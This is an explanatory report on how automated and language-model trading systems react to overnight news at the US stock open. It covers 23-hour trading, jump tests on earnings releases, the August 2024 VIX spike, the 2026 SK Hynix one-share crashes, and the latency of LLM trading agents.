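# Algorithmic trading at the market open after overnight news, and the means of stopping it

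## Trading hours, overnight news and automated traders

In algorithmic trading, a computer sets the timing, price or size of orders with little or no human involvement. The stock market's opening is demanding for these systems because the opening price has to reflect all the news since the previous close, such as company results, interest rate changes and election counts. Traders call the price change from one day's close to the next day's open the overnight move.

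A large overnight move can be the right response to bad news or the result of a broken program. It takes time to find out which, and the orders may trade before anyone does.

### The trading clock

The regular session for US shares runs from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. New York time. Exchanges also offer extended hours, with a pre-market session from 4 a.m. to 9:30 a.m. and an after-hours session from 4 p.m. to 8 p.m. Fewer orders arrive then, and Nasdaq's members must tell customers that trading in these hours carries material risks, according to Mondaq's *SEC Approves Nasdaq Proposal To Expand Trading Hours* (2026). Extended-hours trading still made up 12.82% of total US share volume in August, with 1.20 billion shares a day in the pre-market and 0.90 billion after hours, according to Rosenblatt's *US Securities Volumes* (2026), a broker's monthly count. O'Connor and Carson's *Liquidity Landscape*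 (2026) gives a record 14.5% for June and attributes the rise largely to the pre-market.

The exchanges have traditionally been closed between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. During those hours, shares trade on alternative trading systems (ATSs), private venues that match buyers and sellers but are not exchanges. Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026) lists four that operate overnight: Blue Ocean, Bruce, IBKR Eos and MOON.

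Index futures trade during almost all of these hours. An index future is a contract on the later value of a share index, such as the S&P 500 (500 large US companies) or the Nasdaq-100 (100 large companies listed on Nasdaq). A trader who wants to react at 2 a.m. to news about the whole economy can sell one contract instead of hundreds of shares. *After-hours trading in equity futures markets*, a study from the days of floor trading, found that futures prices reflected much of the news that broke outside normal hours, and that volume and volatility peaked at 8:30 a.m., when the US government publishes economic data.

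| New York time | Session | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 4–9:30 a.m. | Pre-market | Exchanges trade shares, with fewer orders than by day |
| 9:30 a.m. | Opening auction | Waiting orders execute together at one price |
| 9:30 a.m.–4 p.m. | Regular session | Most of the day's volume trades |
| 4–8 p.m. | After-hours | Prices react to results that companies publish after the close |
| 8–9 p.m. | Pause | Exchanges stop; ATSs can stay open |
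| 9 p.m.–4 a.m. | Overnight session | ATSs trade shares; five exchanges plan to join from 6 December 2026 |
| Nearly all weekday hours | Index futures | Prices for the whole market move on overnight news |

In Europe, the regular US session runs from 3:30 p.m. to 10 p.m. Central European Time, and local exchanges open while New York's overnight session is still running, according to UA.News' *US exchanges launch 23-hour stock trading from December 6*, which cites Euronews. The London Stock Exchange has announced LSE 24, a separate weekday venue for trading from 6 p.m. to 8:50 a.m. Central European Time. Tokyo opens at about 7 p.m. New York time, three hours after the US close, so its investors are among the first to trade on late American news.

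Seoul opens at about the same time as Tokyo and ends its regular session at 3:30 p.m. local time. Asianet Newsable's *KOSPI Over SPY, QQQ?* (2026) reports that the Korea Exchange has run an after-market from 4 p.m. to 8 p.m. since 14 September 2026 and plans to add a pre-market by the end of 2027. The exchange left exchange-traded funds (ETFs, funds whose shares trade like a stock and should track the assets they hold) out of the new session because of concerns about volatility. The first evening gave some support to those concerns. Individuals accounted for 93% of the 1.82 trillion won traded, and the exchange's volatility interruptions were triggered 1,637 times, more than four times the regular session's count, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea Exchange after-market draws heavy retail trading, sharp volatility*.

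### The move to 23 hours

Five US exchanges (Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, Cboe EDGX, MEMX and 24X) planned to begin trading 23 hours a day, five days a week, on Sunday 6 December 2026. The week would run from 9 p.m. on Sunday to 8 p.m. on Friday, with a one-hour pause at 8 p.m. from Monday to Thursday. NYSE Arca is the all-electronic sister exchange of the main New York Stock Exchange, which keeps its present hours.

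The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, approved the plans on condition that the industry's shared data feeds were ready to run at night. These feeds, called securities information processors (SIPs), combine quotes and trades from all US exchanges into one stream. *SIPs Receive SEC Approval for Extended Trading Hours Initiative* (SIP Operating Committees, 2026) scheduled six industry tests between 2 October and 4 December. The clearing house for US shares, which stands between buyer and seller until a trade settles, had extended its hours in June. *Lights go up on 23/5 equities trading* (Clancy, 2026) reported on 2 December that the exchanges considered themselves ready but that technical problems could still disrupt the launch. The launch was then on schedule for 6 December, so the overnight figures available at the time cover trading on the ATSs but not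 on the exchanges.

The new session's rules differ from the day's in ways that affect automated trading. The session opens at 9 p.m. without an auction, and the exchanges accept orders from 8:59 p.m., according to Mondaq's *NYSE And Nasdaq Move To 23-Hour Trading Day* (2026). Orders do not carry over between sessions, so a program must resend an unfilled overnight order after 4 a.m. Overnight trades do not count towards a share's official last price. Nasdaq and NYSE Arca accept only limit orders overnight, which set the worst price the sender will accept. Temporary SEC rules also limit trades to a price band, typically within 20% of a reference price. The 9:30 a.m. opening auction is unchanged.

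If word of a company's share sale leaks at 10 p.m., exchange prices can respond at once under the new hours, rather than at 4 a.m. under the old ones. SEC Chairman Atkins argued at a roundtable in September that longer hours let investors react sooner and so reduce the risk that builds up overnight. But The Business Times' *Wall Street is preparing for a stock market that never sleeps* (2026) reports that more than three-quarters of the US fund traders polled by Bloomberg Intelligence opposed an all-night market, citing thin trading, staffing and volatility.

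### Small volume, larger price moves

Overnight trading in US shares is small but growing fast. NYSE (2025) put it at just under 0.11% of total volume in early 2025. SEC staff put it at about 0.9% of share volume in August 2026, up 359% in a year. Its value was US$7.4 billion a day, up 249%, or about 0.8% of the roughly $934 billion that Rosenblatt counted for the whole market. Larry Tabb of Bloomberg Intelligence expects overnight trading to reach 4% to 6% within five years.

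Much of the demand for overnight US trading comes from Asia. The finance professor Bidisha Chakrabarty estimates that the Asia-Pacific region accounts for roughly 80% of overnight US volume (interview summarised in Gupta, *Nasdaq, NYSE to begin 23-hour US stock trading on December 6*). Volume also depends heavily on one country, South Korea. According to SIFMA (2026), the trade association of US securities firms, overnight volume fell from 26.5 million shares a day to 10 million when South Korean access stopped in August 2024, then rose four- to five-fold within a month after access resumed.

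In August 2026, just 15 stocks made up about half of overnight share volume, compared with 256 in the regular session. The bid-ask spread, the gap between the best prices offered by buyers and sellers, is also wider overnight. Chakrabarty puts it at about three times the daytime spread, and a 2025 BlackRock study found an average of nearly ten times for BlackRock's most active ETFs. The two figures cover different securities, but both mean that a modest order can move a price further overnight than during the day. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, gives investors much the same warning in CNA's *Wall Street's 23-hour trading day opens new opportunities for Asian investors*.

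Futures give a better measure of how much of the day's price movement happens at night, because they trade actively then. Gupta's *23×5 trading begins Dec 6* reports a Bloomberg analysis of a decade of data. The hours from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. account for about 5% of trading volume in S&P 500 futures but 14% of the day's price variance (the average squared size of price changes). For Nasdaq-100 futures, the figures are about 6% and 12%. Variance per contract traded in those hours is therefore two to three times the average for the whole day.

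Those seven hours are about 30% of a 23-hour day, so the night is on average calmer per hour than the day. That average combines long quiet stretches with a few very volatile ones. The window also excludes company results at 4:05 p.m. and economic data at 8:30 a.m., so the share of variance from all hours outside the regular session must be higher than 14%.

### The automated traders at an open

The automated systems that trade when the market opens have different purposes. Some belong to high-frequency traders, firms that trade for themselves with very fast systems and send and cancel many orders. Others place orders for investors who may hold a share for years.

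A market maker continuously offers to buy and to sell, and earns the difference between the two prices. When news breaks, its program has to update both prices before a faster firm trades against the old ones. The market maker also carries inventory risk, the chance that shares or contracts it has bought lose value before it can sell them. Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that market makers usually end up holding S&P 500 futures after a day of heavy selling, and that they take on this risk because they expect to sell at a higher price as new participants arrive overnight.

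Market makers also sell shares they do not yet own. US rules normally require brokers to locate shares to borrow before such a sale. Market makers told the SEC that they could not locate shares in the middle of the night, and the SEC waived the requirement for overnight trading for one year. Joseph Saluzzi of the broker Themis Trading called the waiver reckless. The SEC's Jamie Selway answered that sellers must still deliver the shares.

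Arbitrageurs look for two prices that should match but do not. Suppose S&P 500 futures fall 1% at 5 a.m. while buyers are still bidding the old price for an ETF that tracks the same index. An arbitrage program sells the ETF and buys the future, which closes the gap. Such trades quickly spread a shock from one contract to ETFs and individual shares, even when no news directly concerns those companies.

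News traders profit when they judge correctly how news will affect a share and trade before its price adjusts. Their programs take in headlines, company filings and economic data, classify each item as good or bad for a given share, and send an order.

Execution algorithms carry out decisions that an investor has already made. A pension fund that wants to buy 500,000 shares would push the price up with a single order, so its broker's program splits the purchase into small orders spread over hours. A common benchmark is the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), the total money paid in all trades divided by the total number of shares traded. If 100 shares trade at $50 and 900 at $48, the VWAP is $48.20. Such a program may not take the news into account, and can keep buying as the price falls because its schedule requires it.

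Gupta notes that from 6 December the published VWAP is due to start accumulating at about 9 p.m., even for firms that don't trade overnight, and brokers have to decide which hours their programs should follow. Overnight volume is too small to change the average much for most shares, though it could for the 15 busiest.

The newest programs are language-model agents, which are built around a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text. They can process an article or an earnings call without a prepared list of keywords. Some only give a person an assessment, while others can send orders. Their purpose overlaps with that of the news traders, but they are slower.

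Neudata's *Trading in the dark* describes the existing overnight sessions as dominated by retail investors (individuals trading for themselves). Hubert De Jesus of BlackRock expects institutions to trade overnight at first mainly when an event gives them a reason to, since a fund cannot rebalance 200 holdings when trading is concentrated in 15. An overnight price can therefore reflect the views of few professionals until pre-market trading picks up.

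### Overnight shocks

An overnight shock is an event outside regular trading hours that abruptly changes, or threatens to change, the price at which shares next open. It can take three forms.

Company news is the most common kind of overnight news. By Bloomberg's count, at least one major story about a US-listed company breaks outside regular hours on nearly 44% of weeknights. Results from foreign companies can also move American shares. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, reported results during the US night on 29 January 2025, and its US-listed shares opened 6.4% higher. Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, American firms in the same business, gained between 2.6% and 4.1%, while broad market ETFs barely moved. Across 121 such reports from Asian and European chip companies since 2016, US chip-equipment shares moved about 2.6 times as much as normal at the open.

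Economic and political news affects the whole market. The variance of Nasdaq-100 futures is about three times its usual level in the hour after a Bank of Japan decision, and about eleven times its usual level on US election and referendum nights.

Unlike news, a technology failure carries no information about what any company is worth. On 22 August 2013, according to Protos' *Nasdaq, NYSE Arca to start 23/5 trading next week*, repeated connection attempts from NYSE Arca overloaded the data feed for Nasdaq-listed shares and led to a trading freeze. That happened during the day, but longer trading hours mean a similar fault could now occur at 2 a.m., and they leave one hour each weekday for maintenance.

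### Malfunction and correct reaction

An algorithm malfunctions when it sends orders that its owner did not intend. The program may misplace a decimal point in an earnings figure, repeat an order it has already sent, or trade on a price that stopped updating an hour ago. A reaction is correct when the information is true, the programs work as designed, and the price moves because the value of the shares has changed. The size of the move does not distinguish a malfunction from a correct reaction, because a drug company can properly lose half its value after a failed trial, while a faulty program may push a share only 2% from its correct price.

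Who is trading and which other shares move are better clues to whether a price move is an error. Lam Research and its competitors rose together after ASML's results, as one would expect when many firms draw the same conclusion from real news. A fall looks more like an error when competitors' shares hold steady, most of the selling comes from one firm and there has been no announcement. A quick return to the old price also suggests a mistake, but this clue is less reliable at night, because part of a justified fall may reverse once more buyers arrive. "Thin markets can produce disproportionate price movements," Linda Giordano of Crisil Coalition Greenwich told The Business Times. Some cases are harder to classify, such as a program that works exactly as designed but trades on a false headline.

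The right way to intervene depends on the cause of the problem. Cutting off a firm whose program is malfunctioning stops the malfunction, but it won't stop a fall in which hundreds of firms have each concluded that prices should be lower. During such a fall, cutting off a market maker whose program is working properly removes orders that other traders need. Halting trading for everyone gives people time to read the news, but it does not remove the reason to sell.

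Several people have the power to act, if they are awake and at their desks:

- The trader who runs the program can change its settings or switch it off, and usually knows best what it was meant to do.
- A risk officer at the same firm can overrule the trader and stop all of the firm's orders, for instance with a kill switch, which cancels unexecuted orders at once and blocks new ones.
- The broker can refuse a client's orders. Only member broker-dealers may trade directly on Nasdaq and NYSE Arca overnight, so everyone else's orders pass through such a firm.
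- An exchange official can halt a share or cancel trades at clearly mistaken prices.
- The regulator can suspend trading in a security, and writes the rules under which the others act.

The trader and the risk officer can inspect the program but know little about what other firms are doing. Exchange officials can see every firm's orders on their own market, but not the instructions that produced them. In the first moments after a shock, none of them has enough information to tell whether prices are falling because of a faulty program or because the news justifies it.

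## How prices react while the exchange is closed

Most news about large US companies arrives while the exchanges are closed. *Does Overnight News Explain Overnight Returns?* (Glasserman, Krstovski and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2.4 million Reuters articles on S&P 500 companies and found that roughly two-thirds had appeared outside the regular session. Automated systems can trade on such news within milliseconds. For the most heavily traded shares, the price is on average close to its new level within minutes. In more thinly traded markets, the price can be badly wrong, and other programs may act on it before anyone corrects it.

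### From a press release to a trade

Company results are the easiest case to study, because companies announce the date in advance and publish figures that a program can compare with forecasts. More than 95% of US companies report outside regular hours, according to earlier counts cited by Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev (2024), in *Warp Speed Price Moves*. A typical reaction has five steps:

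1. The company publishes its results through a distribution service such as Business Wire or PR Newswire, often at about 4:05 p.m. Data vendors convert the release into a machine-readable feed, which labels each figure so that a program can find it without reading the text.
2. A news-trading program calculates the surprise, which is the reported figure minus the forecast.
3. The program estimates how far the share price should move, compares that with the cost of trading, and decides whether to send an order.
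4. The order trades against quotes that other firms have not yet updated. Market makers cancel their remaining old quotes and post new ones.
5. Programs that trade index futures, ETFs and competitors' shares use the new price to adjust their own quotes.

The usual figure for the surprise is earnings per share, the company's profit divided by its number of shares. Christensen and his co-authors measure it in units of the analysts' disagreement:

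surprise = (reported earnings per share − average forecast) ÷ standard deviation of the forecasts

If analysts' forecasts average $1.00, with a standard deviation of 4 cents, a report of $1.10 is a surprise of +2.5 standard deviations. The same 10-cent difference would be a smaller surprise if the forecasts had varied more.

A program can calculate this number correctly and still misjudge the news. In August 2020 the software company Salesforce reported $1.44 a share against a forecast of $0.66, a surprise of about 20 standard deviations. The cause was a $617 million paper gain on its investment in another company, nCino. In October 2011 Netflix beat its forecast by 22 cents but sharply lowered its guidance, its outlook for later quarters. A program that traded only on the headline figure would have bought just before the shares fell more than 20% that evening. Language models can also read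 the guidance, but they take longer.

When Apple released its results on 30 July 2020, the first trades came 15 milliseconds later, and more than 800 followed within the first second. Trading then almost stopped for a few seconds before picking up again, around the time slower firms had probably joined. It averaged more than 165 trades a second over the first minute. Christensen and colleagues suggest that the earliest trades may have come from algorithms trading against out-of-date quotes. The 15-millisecond figure is uncertain because the databases round announcement times to the nearest minute, so it is accurate only if the release went out almost exactly on the minute.

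### Testing for a jump

One fast reaction may not be typical, so Christensen and his co-authors examined how often a price jumps to a new level instead of moving there in many small steps. They studied the 50 S&P 500 companies with the heaviest after-hours trading on results days. Their data run from June 2008 to December 2020 and contain almost 90 billion quotes and 8 billion trades.

Thin trading while the exchange is closed makes price reactions hard to measure. If buyers bid $99.70 and sellers ask $100.30, successive trades can alternate between those two prices. These apparent movements of 0.6%, which statisticians call noise, occur even though nothing has changed the share's value.

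The test compares two measures of how much a price has varied. In the formulas, *r* is the return (the percentage price change) from one observation to the next:

realised variance = sum of *r*ᵢ²

bipower variation = (π ÷ 2) × sum of |*r*ᵢ| × |*r*ᵢ₊₁|

Realised variance and bipower variation are nearly equal when a price moves in small steps. A jump raises realised variance much more, because realised variance squares the jump while bipower variation multiplies it by the ordinary return next to it. Take five returns of 0.1%, 0.1%, 5%, 0.1% and 0.1%. Realised variance is 25.04 and bipower variation is about 1.6, so the jump accounts for roughly 94% of the variation.

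To remove the noise, the authors average neighbouring prices before calculating returns. Averaging largely cancels the alternation between the bid and the ask but preserves a lasting change of level. They also multiply returns that lie a full averaging window apart, so that one jump cannot appear in both. They then divide the difference between the two measures by its estimated margin of error, and count a jump only when the result is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

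This test detected a jump on 91.06% of days with results and 3.67% of days without, measured from 9:30 a.m. to 6:30 p.m. The regular session alone had jumps only 2.95% of the time. An older test, which uses five-minute intervals and does not remove the noise, detected jumps on 40.40% of results days and 14.38% of other days, so it missed many real jumps and reported many false ones.

The chance of a jump hardly depended on the size of the earnings surprise. Even results that match the forecast remove uncertainty about what the company will report, and they can come with new guidance. But large positive surprises led on average to large gains in the first minute, and large negative ones to large losses.

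### What a few seconds are worth

A price can jump too far or not far enough, so the frequency of jumps does not show whether the new price is right. If it is right, a trader who arrives after the jump should not be able to profit from the published figures. Christensen and his co-authors tested this with a trading rule that predicted a share's return in the first minute from the earnings surprise, using data from past announcements. The rule was to buy if the predicted return was above 0.75%, bet on a fall if it was below −0.75%, and close each position at 6:30 p.m. Of 2,193 announcements, 826 led to a trade.

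| How the trader enters | Average return per trade, 2008–2020 | 2008–2015 | 2016–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the price of the first trade after the news | 1.80% | 2.30% | 1.11% |
| Halfway between bid and ask | 1.50% | 2.00% | 0.80% |
| At the quoted bid or ask, without delay | 0.72% | Above 0.72% | Small, not statistically significant |
| At the quoted bid or ask, after 5 seconds | 0.41% | Above 0.41% | Slightly negative, not significant |
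| At the quoted bid or ask, after 10 seconds | 0.28%, not significant | 0.80% | Slightly negative, not significant |

Only the fastest firms could expect to get the price in the top row, because it includes trades against quotes posted before the news. Large institutions can often trade halfway between the bid and the ask. The last three rows are more realistic for everyone else, because a buyer pays the asking price and a seller accepts the bid.

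Over the whole period, a delay of five seconds reduced the profit left after paying the spread by 0.31 percentage points, or more than two-fifths. The spread narrowed after the news, so traders who waited paid less to trade, but the price had usually moved by more than they saved. On results days the median spread, as a percentage of the price, was 0.05% at the close and about 0.6% at the announcement, and it fell to about 0.3% some 10 to 20 minutes later.

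In 2016–2020, a trader who paid the spread could no longer count on a profit even by trading immediately after the release, so a person who read it first was too late to profit from the headline figure. The study divides its data at 2016 because of two changes in market structure. The last electronic communication network, an older type of private trading venue, closed in 2015, and from April 2016 more brokers had to disclose their trading volumes. After-hours volume was also growing, so the results do not show that these changes made prices adjust faster.

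In those later years, prices had mostly finished adjusting after five minutes, and a position held until the next morning's open earned little more than one closed at 6:30 p.m. The opening price of these 50 shares therefore tends to reflect the evening's results already, unless something else happens overnight.

The trading rule used only one number from each release, and its returns exclude the effect of the trader's own order on the price, so they apply to small trades. The study stops at 6:30 p.m. Pre-market trading was too thin for the jump test, and the overnight session was outside the sample. The speed of adjustment at 4:05 p.m., when many professionals are waiting for a scheduled release, is weak evidence of how fast prices adjust to unscheduled news at 2 a.m.

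### From one share to the rest of the market

An earnings report can change the value of other companies too, as ASML's results did for its American competitors. Christensen and his co-authors measured how often this produced a jump. When none of the 50 companies reported, a share jumped 4.18% of the time. On days when Intel reported, three other chip companies jumped more often, with Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) jumping 44% of the time, Micron 30% and Nvidia 20%. When Walt Disney reported, every other share in their comparison of the 25 most actively traded jumped less than 10% of the time.

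Some companies' earnings reports move the whole market. SPY, an ETF that tracks the S&P 500, jumped on 30% of the days when Apple reported, compared with 3.6% of days when none of the 50 companies did. Apple is a large part of the index, so a jump in its shares moves the ETF even if no other share price changes. The researchers removed this direct effect before running the test, so the remaining jumps reflect price changes in other companies.

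Other companies' shares moved much less than those of the company that reported. A trader who applied the same kind of rule to them would have earned 0.03% to 0.04% per trade before costs, but would have lost money after paying the spread.

Competitors' shares are also of limited help in identifying an error, since AMD did not jump on 56% of the days when Intel reported. A risk officer who treated every isolated move as a malfunction would often stop a program that was trading correctly on real news.

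### Shares that hardly trade

Most companies attract far less after-hours trading than Apple or Intel. In *How is Earnings News Transmitted to Stock Prices?*, Grégoire and Martineau (2022) found that after-hours prices respond to earnings surprises mainly through changes in quotes, with few trades. The asking price rises quickly after good news and the bid follows more slowly, while after bad news the bid falls first.

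After good news, a market maker raises the asking price before the bid, because only the old asking price exposes them to a loss. Suppose a share is worth $50, and a market maker bids $48 and asks $52. If good results raise its value to $55, anyone who buys at $52 gains $3 at the market maker's expense, so the asking price has to change at once. The old bid of $48 is harmless, because nobody who has read the results will sell at that price. The spread therefore widens further until the bid rises too.

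A wide spread can also make correct information worthless to a trader. If the results had raised the value only to $51.50, a trader who knew them in advance would still have had to pay $52. Grégoire and Martineau found that for most announcements, the next day's closing price lay inside the spread quoted before the news.

Christensen and his co-authors found the opposite. In their sample, the price at 6:30 p.m. was outside the earlier spread after 92.66% of announcements. They attribute the difference from Grégoire and Martineau's results mainly to the choice of companies. Grégoire and Martineau studied about 1,500 large, medium-sized and small companies, and a fifth of the shares did not trade at all after hours. Even among S&P 500 companies, the median number of after-hours trades on a results day was 70, and for the small companies it was 7. Spreads were often above 20% of the price. Grégoire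 and Martineau's data also end in 2015, before the period in which the most active shares adjusted fastest, and they measured prices by the minute instead of trade by trade.

Both findings can therefore be right. The fast reaction is typical of a small number of companies, but the 50 shares concerned accounted for 46.89% of after-hours trades in S&P 500 companies.

*Price Discovery and Trading After Hours* (2003), by Barclay and Hendershott, found that after-hours prices did not fully reflect the available information. After-hours trading has grown a great deal since then, but mostly around news. Facebook averaged 76,129 after-hours trades on days when it reported results and 891 on other days, according to Christensen and colleagues. On a quiet evening, even a very large company's share price may depend on only a few orders.

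### The VIX spike of 5 August 2024

Some programs use prices from thin markets to estimate other things, such as the level of risk. One measure of risk is the VIX, which uses the prices of S&P 500 options to estimate how much the index will move over the next month. A put option gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price, called the strike, so investors buy puts as insurance against a fall. The exchange company Cboe publishes the VIX during the regular session and for several hours before it.

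On the morning of 5 August 2024, after Japanese shares had fallen 12%, the VIX rose 180% to almost 66. It had reached that level in only two earlier periods, the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 crash of March 2020. It dropped sharply within hours of the US open and ended the day at about 39. Todorov and Vilkov (2024) traced the spike largely to wider gaps between bid and ask quotes in *Anatomy of the VIX spike in August 2024*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS).

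The VIX formula uses the midpoint between the bid and the ask for each option, whether or not anyone trades. Suppose a put has a bid of 5 cents and an ask of 15 cents, so the midpoint is 10 cents. If both quotes rise by 5 cents, the midpoint rises to 15. If instead the bid rises to 10 cents and a nervous market maker raises the ask to 30, the midpoint doubles to 20, even if no one has traded the option.

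The formula also weights each option by the inverse square of its strike, so an option with a strike 20% below the current index level gets about 1.6 times the weight of one with a strike at that level. Puts with low strikes are cheap and trade rarely, which makes their midpoints more sensitive to a wider spread. On 5 August the spread on some of them exceeded 80% of the midpoint, compared with about 25% on other days. Puts with strikes below the index level accounted for around 86% of the spike. The volume of S&P 500 options traded before the open was less than one-eightieth of the volume in the regular session.

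The market makers had reason to widen their quotes, since they had sold many puts over the preceding days and expected more buyers than sellers. Todorov and Vilkov found no sign that their systems had malfunctioned. Each firm was protecting itself from a loss, and the wider quotes led the formula to produce a reading associated with a major crisis.

Cboe disputed the criticism. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Wall Street's fear gauge spike isn't that surprising in panicked market* (2024), S&P 500 futures were down 4.5% at the peak of the spike, and Mandy Xu, Cboe's head of derivatives market intelligence, equated that to annualised volatility of 70. The comparison holds only if moves of 4.5% continue every day for the month that the VIX covers. A month with one daily move of 4.5% and 20 of 1% has annualised volatility of about 22.

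Prices of VIX futures support the BIS account. These contracts let traders bet on the level of the VIX at a later date, and the August contract rose by only about 5 points while the index rose by 42. Part of that gap is normal, because a contract that expires later should react less to a temporary panic, but its record size is harder to explain without the distorted quotes. Fear had still risen a good deal, since about 15 of the 42 points remained at the close.

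Investors use the VIX in risk management and trading decisions, so a false reading can affect markets beyond options. A fund programmed to sell shares when the VIX rises might do so at the open because of quotes at which almost nobody had traded. Todorov and Vilkov warn of effects on the wider market, but they do not link particular sales that day to the spike. An outage at an overnight trading venue the same day added to the disruption by preventing its customers from trading there while futures were falling.

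### The SK Hynix trades of 2026

Two incidents in Seoul show more direct damage. Nextrade, an alternative trading venue that opened in March 2025, runs a pre-market session from 8 a.m. to 8:50 a.m. It matches orders continuously from the start, whereas the main Korea Exchange opens with an auction. If few orders are waiting at 8 a.m., one buyer and one seller can set the share price of a very large company.

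That happened on 28 July 2026 to SK Hynix, one of the world's largest memory chip makers. One share traded at 1.272 million won, the lowest price the daily limit allowed and about 30% below the previous close of 1.816 million won. Buyers quickly brought the price back to normal, according to Herald Business' *Anomalous pre-market trade triggers W80b in forced liquidations*.

By then other automated systems had used the price. Hyperliquid, a crypto derivatives exchange, offered a perpetual future (a contract with no expiry date) that tracked SK Hynix's share price. A separate company, Trade.xyz, designed the contract, which took its reference price from an oracle, a service that passes outside prices to a trading platform. The oracle did not filter out the one-share trade, and the contract's price fell about 17.9%.

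Many holders had borrowed to increase their bets. A trader who puts up $1,000 to control $10,000 of contracts loses the whole stake after a 10% fall, so the platform automatically closes such positions before the losses grow. Within two minutes, these forced closures, called liquidations, totaled about $57.4 million. The blockchain data company Allium estimated that more than 900 users lost $17.4 million, according to 세계일보's *하이닉스 1주 하한가에 가상자산 파생상품 800억대 청산 쓰나미*. Trade.xyz promised to cover the liquidation losses in full as a one-time measure.

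The share that set off the liquidations cost less than $900 at the exchange rate of the time. An attacker could therefore bet against the perpetual future and then sell one share of SK Hynix at a very low price. Park Seong-je, an analyst at Shinhan Investment, warned that traders might target the opening price in this way. Nobody has shown that the trade of 28 July was deliberate.

It happened again on 6 August, when 11 SK hynix shares traded at 1.168 million won at the start of the session, 29.97% below the previous close. 김 (2026), in *자고 일어나니 ‘하이닉스 하한가’…프리마켓 ‘11주 장난질’에 뒷목 잡았다*, reports that an automatic interruption then switched the stock to a two-minute auction. After trading resumed, the loss shrank to about 2% by the end of the session. Small trades can also push prices up. On the same morning, two other Korean companies opened at their upper price limits on trades of one share each,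 according to 龙, in *SK海力士盘前一度跌停30%，Nextrade宣布将引入波动熔断机制*.

This time the liquidations on Hyperliquid totaled only about $230,000. Allium's head of research said the first incident had already removed most of the positions held with borrowed money, according to 金融界's *1股SK海力士触发6000万美元爆仓后，韩国Nextrade紧急叫停盘前极限价格下单* (2026). The smaller total therefore does not show that the platforms had become safer.

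Nextrade responded by temporarily banning pre-market orders at the 30% limit from 12 August, to guard against typing errors. It also planned, from 14 September, to collect orders for two minutes and match them at a single price whenever someone submitted an order at least 10% away from the reference price. Both rules act on the share price, but neither stops a derivatives platform from relying on a tiny trade. Park argued that oracles needed their own controls. Analysts suggested that an oracle could ignore trades below a minimum size, combine prices from several markets or use an average over time. An average slows the reaction to real news, so holders would trade for a while at an outdated price.

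Later on 6 August, SK Hynix fell as much as 9.8% in regular trading on the Korea Exchange. 钛媒体's *SK海力士在Nextrade盘前交易惊现30%闪崩，上周以来第二次出现异常波动* attributes the fall to a weak revenue outlook from the American memory-chip company SanDisk and a wider decline in chip shares. The fall had an ordinary cause, yet it nearly reached the 10% that Nextrade had chosen as a sign of trouble. A slightly worse outlook could have taken it past 10%, which is a reason to respond with a short auction that lets the price keep falling rather than reject the orders outright.

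## Language models that trade on overnight news

A language model takes longer to interpret news than a simpler program, and other traders move the price in the meantime. In a blinded test on 2026 data, several models' readings of the morning's news matched the direction large US shares had moved overnight. But they did not predict how the shares moved after the open, and someone who buys at the open can profit only from that later move.

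### The model's place in a trading system

In a survey of 185 studies, Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, divide a trading agent into four parts:

- Perception collects prices, news and company filings and converts them into a form that the model can use.
- Memory stores earlier events, trades and their outcomes.
- Reasoning turns this material into a decision.
- Execution turns the decision into orders and allows for trading costs.

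Trading systems differ in how much of this work they give to the language model. *Track or Follow?* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model only to answer fixed questions about each news item, such as whether a development helps or harms the company. Ordinary code then combines the answers with price and accounting data and sets the size of every position. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) gives the model more freedom. The model receives a description of the market, its own portfolio and 56 shares, and replies with a list of orders.

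Feng's team asks its questions in a format that suits decision models, a newer type of system that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Such a model might give a 70% chance that a piece of news is good for the company. Trading code can use that number without interpreting a paragraph.

### How long a decision takes

A generative model writes its answer one small piece at a time, so longer reasoning takes more time. Delays add up when an agent calls several models in turn. TradingAgents, a widely used research framework, divides the work among agents with roles such as analyst, trader and risk manager. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) timed five complete runs of the framework in its fastest configuration and found a median of more than 240 seconds per decision. A typical setup would be slower.

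| Type of system | Time needed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency trading | Less than 0.0001 seconds (100 microseconds) | Wang and Saxena, from earlier literature |
| Other algorithmic trading | Less than 0.1 seconds | Wang and Saxena, from earlier literature |
| Light language model | Hundreds of milliseconds | Xia and colleagues |
| Small commercial model answering fixed questions | 95% of requests within 1.84 seconds | Feng and colleagues |
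| TradingAgents | More than 240 seconds | Wang and Saxena, measured |

These times are for different tasks, so only their orders of magnitude are comparable. A full trading decision also takes more than a single request to a model. Feng's system needs at least two requests in sequence for each news item, one to screen it and one to assess it.

*Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) formalizes the cost of delay. An agent observes the market at time *t*, spends Δ seconds computing, and acts at time *t* + Δ. Its reward depends on its decision and on the state of the market when the order arrives. Suppose good news raises the value of a share from $100 to $104. Before costs, a fast program that buys at $101 gains $3, while a slower agent that reaches the same correct conclusion but buys at $103.90 gains 10 cents. A larger, slower model can therefore earn less than a small one even if it understands the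 news better.

Four minutes is a long time after a scheduled results release, because the prices of the most active shares had mostly adjusted within five minutes in 2016–2020. It matters less for news at 10 p.m., when a trader who waits for the opening auction has more than 11 hours. But other traders have those hours too, and those who trade overnight or in the pre-market can move the price before the auction.

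The news itself can also be late. Feng and colleagues compared 2,709 news items about earnings with the results that the companies filed with the SEC at around the same time. They found that 72% of the items appeared after the filing, with a median delay of 32 minutes. To avoid this delay, a model's owner would need to feed it the company's own release, because a faster model would still receive the news late.

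### A blinded test at the open

In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trader who waits for the open can still profit from overnight news. At 9:15 a.m. each trading day, their models received the news about S&P 500 companies published since the previous close. The researchers had removed company names, dates and any mention of price moves from the text. The models forecast how each share would perform over the next five trading days, relative to the market and the share's sector.

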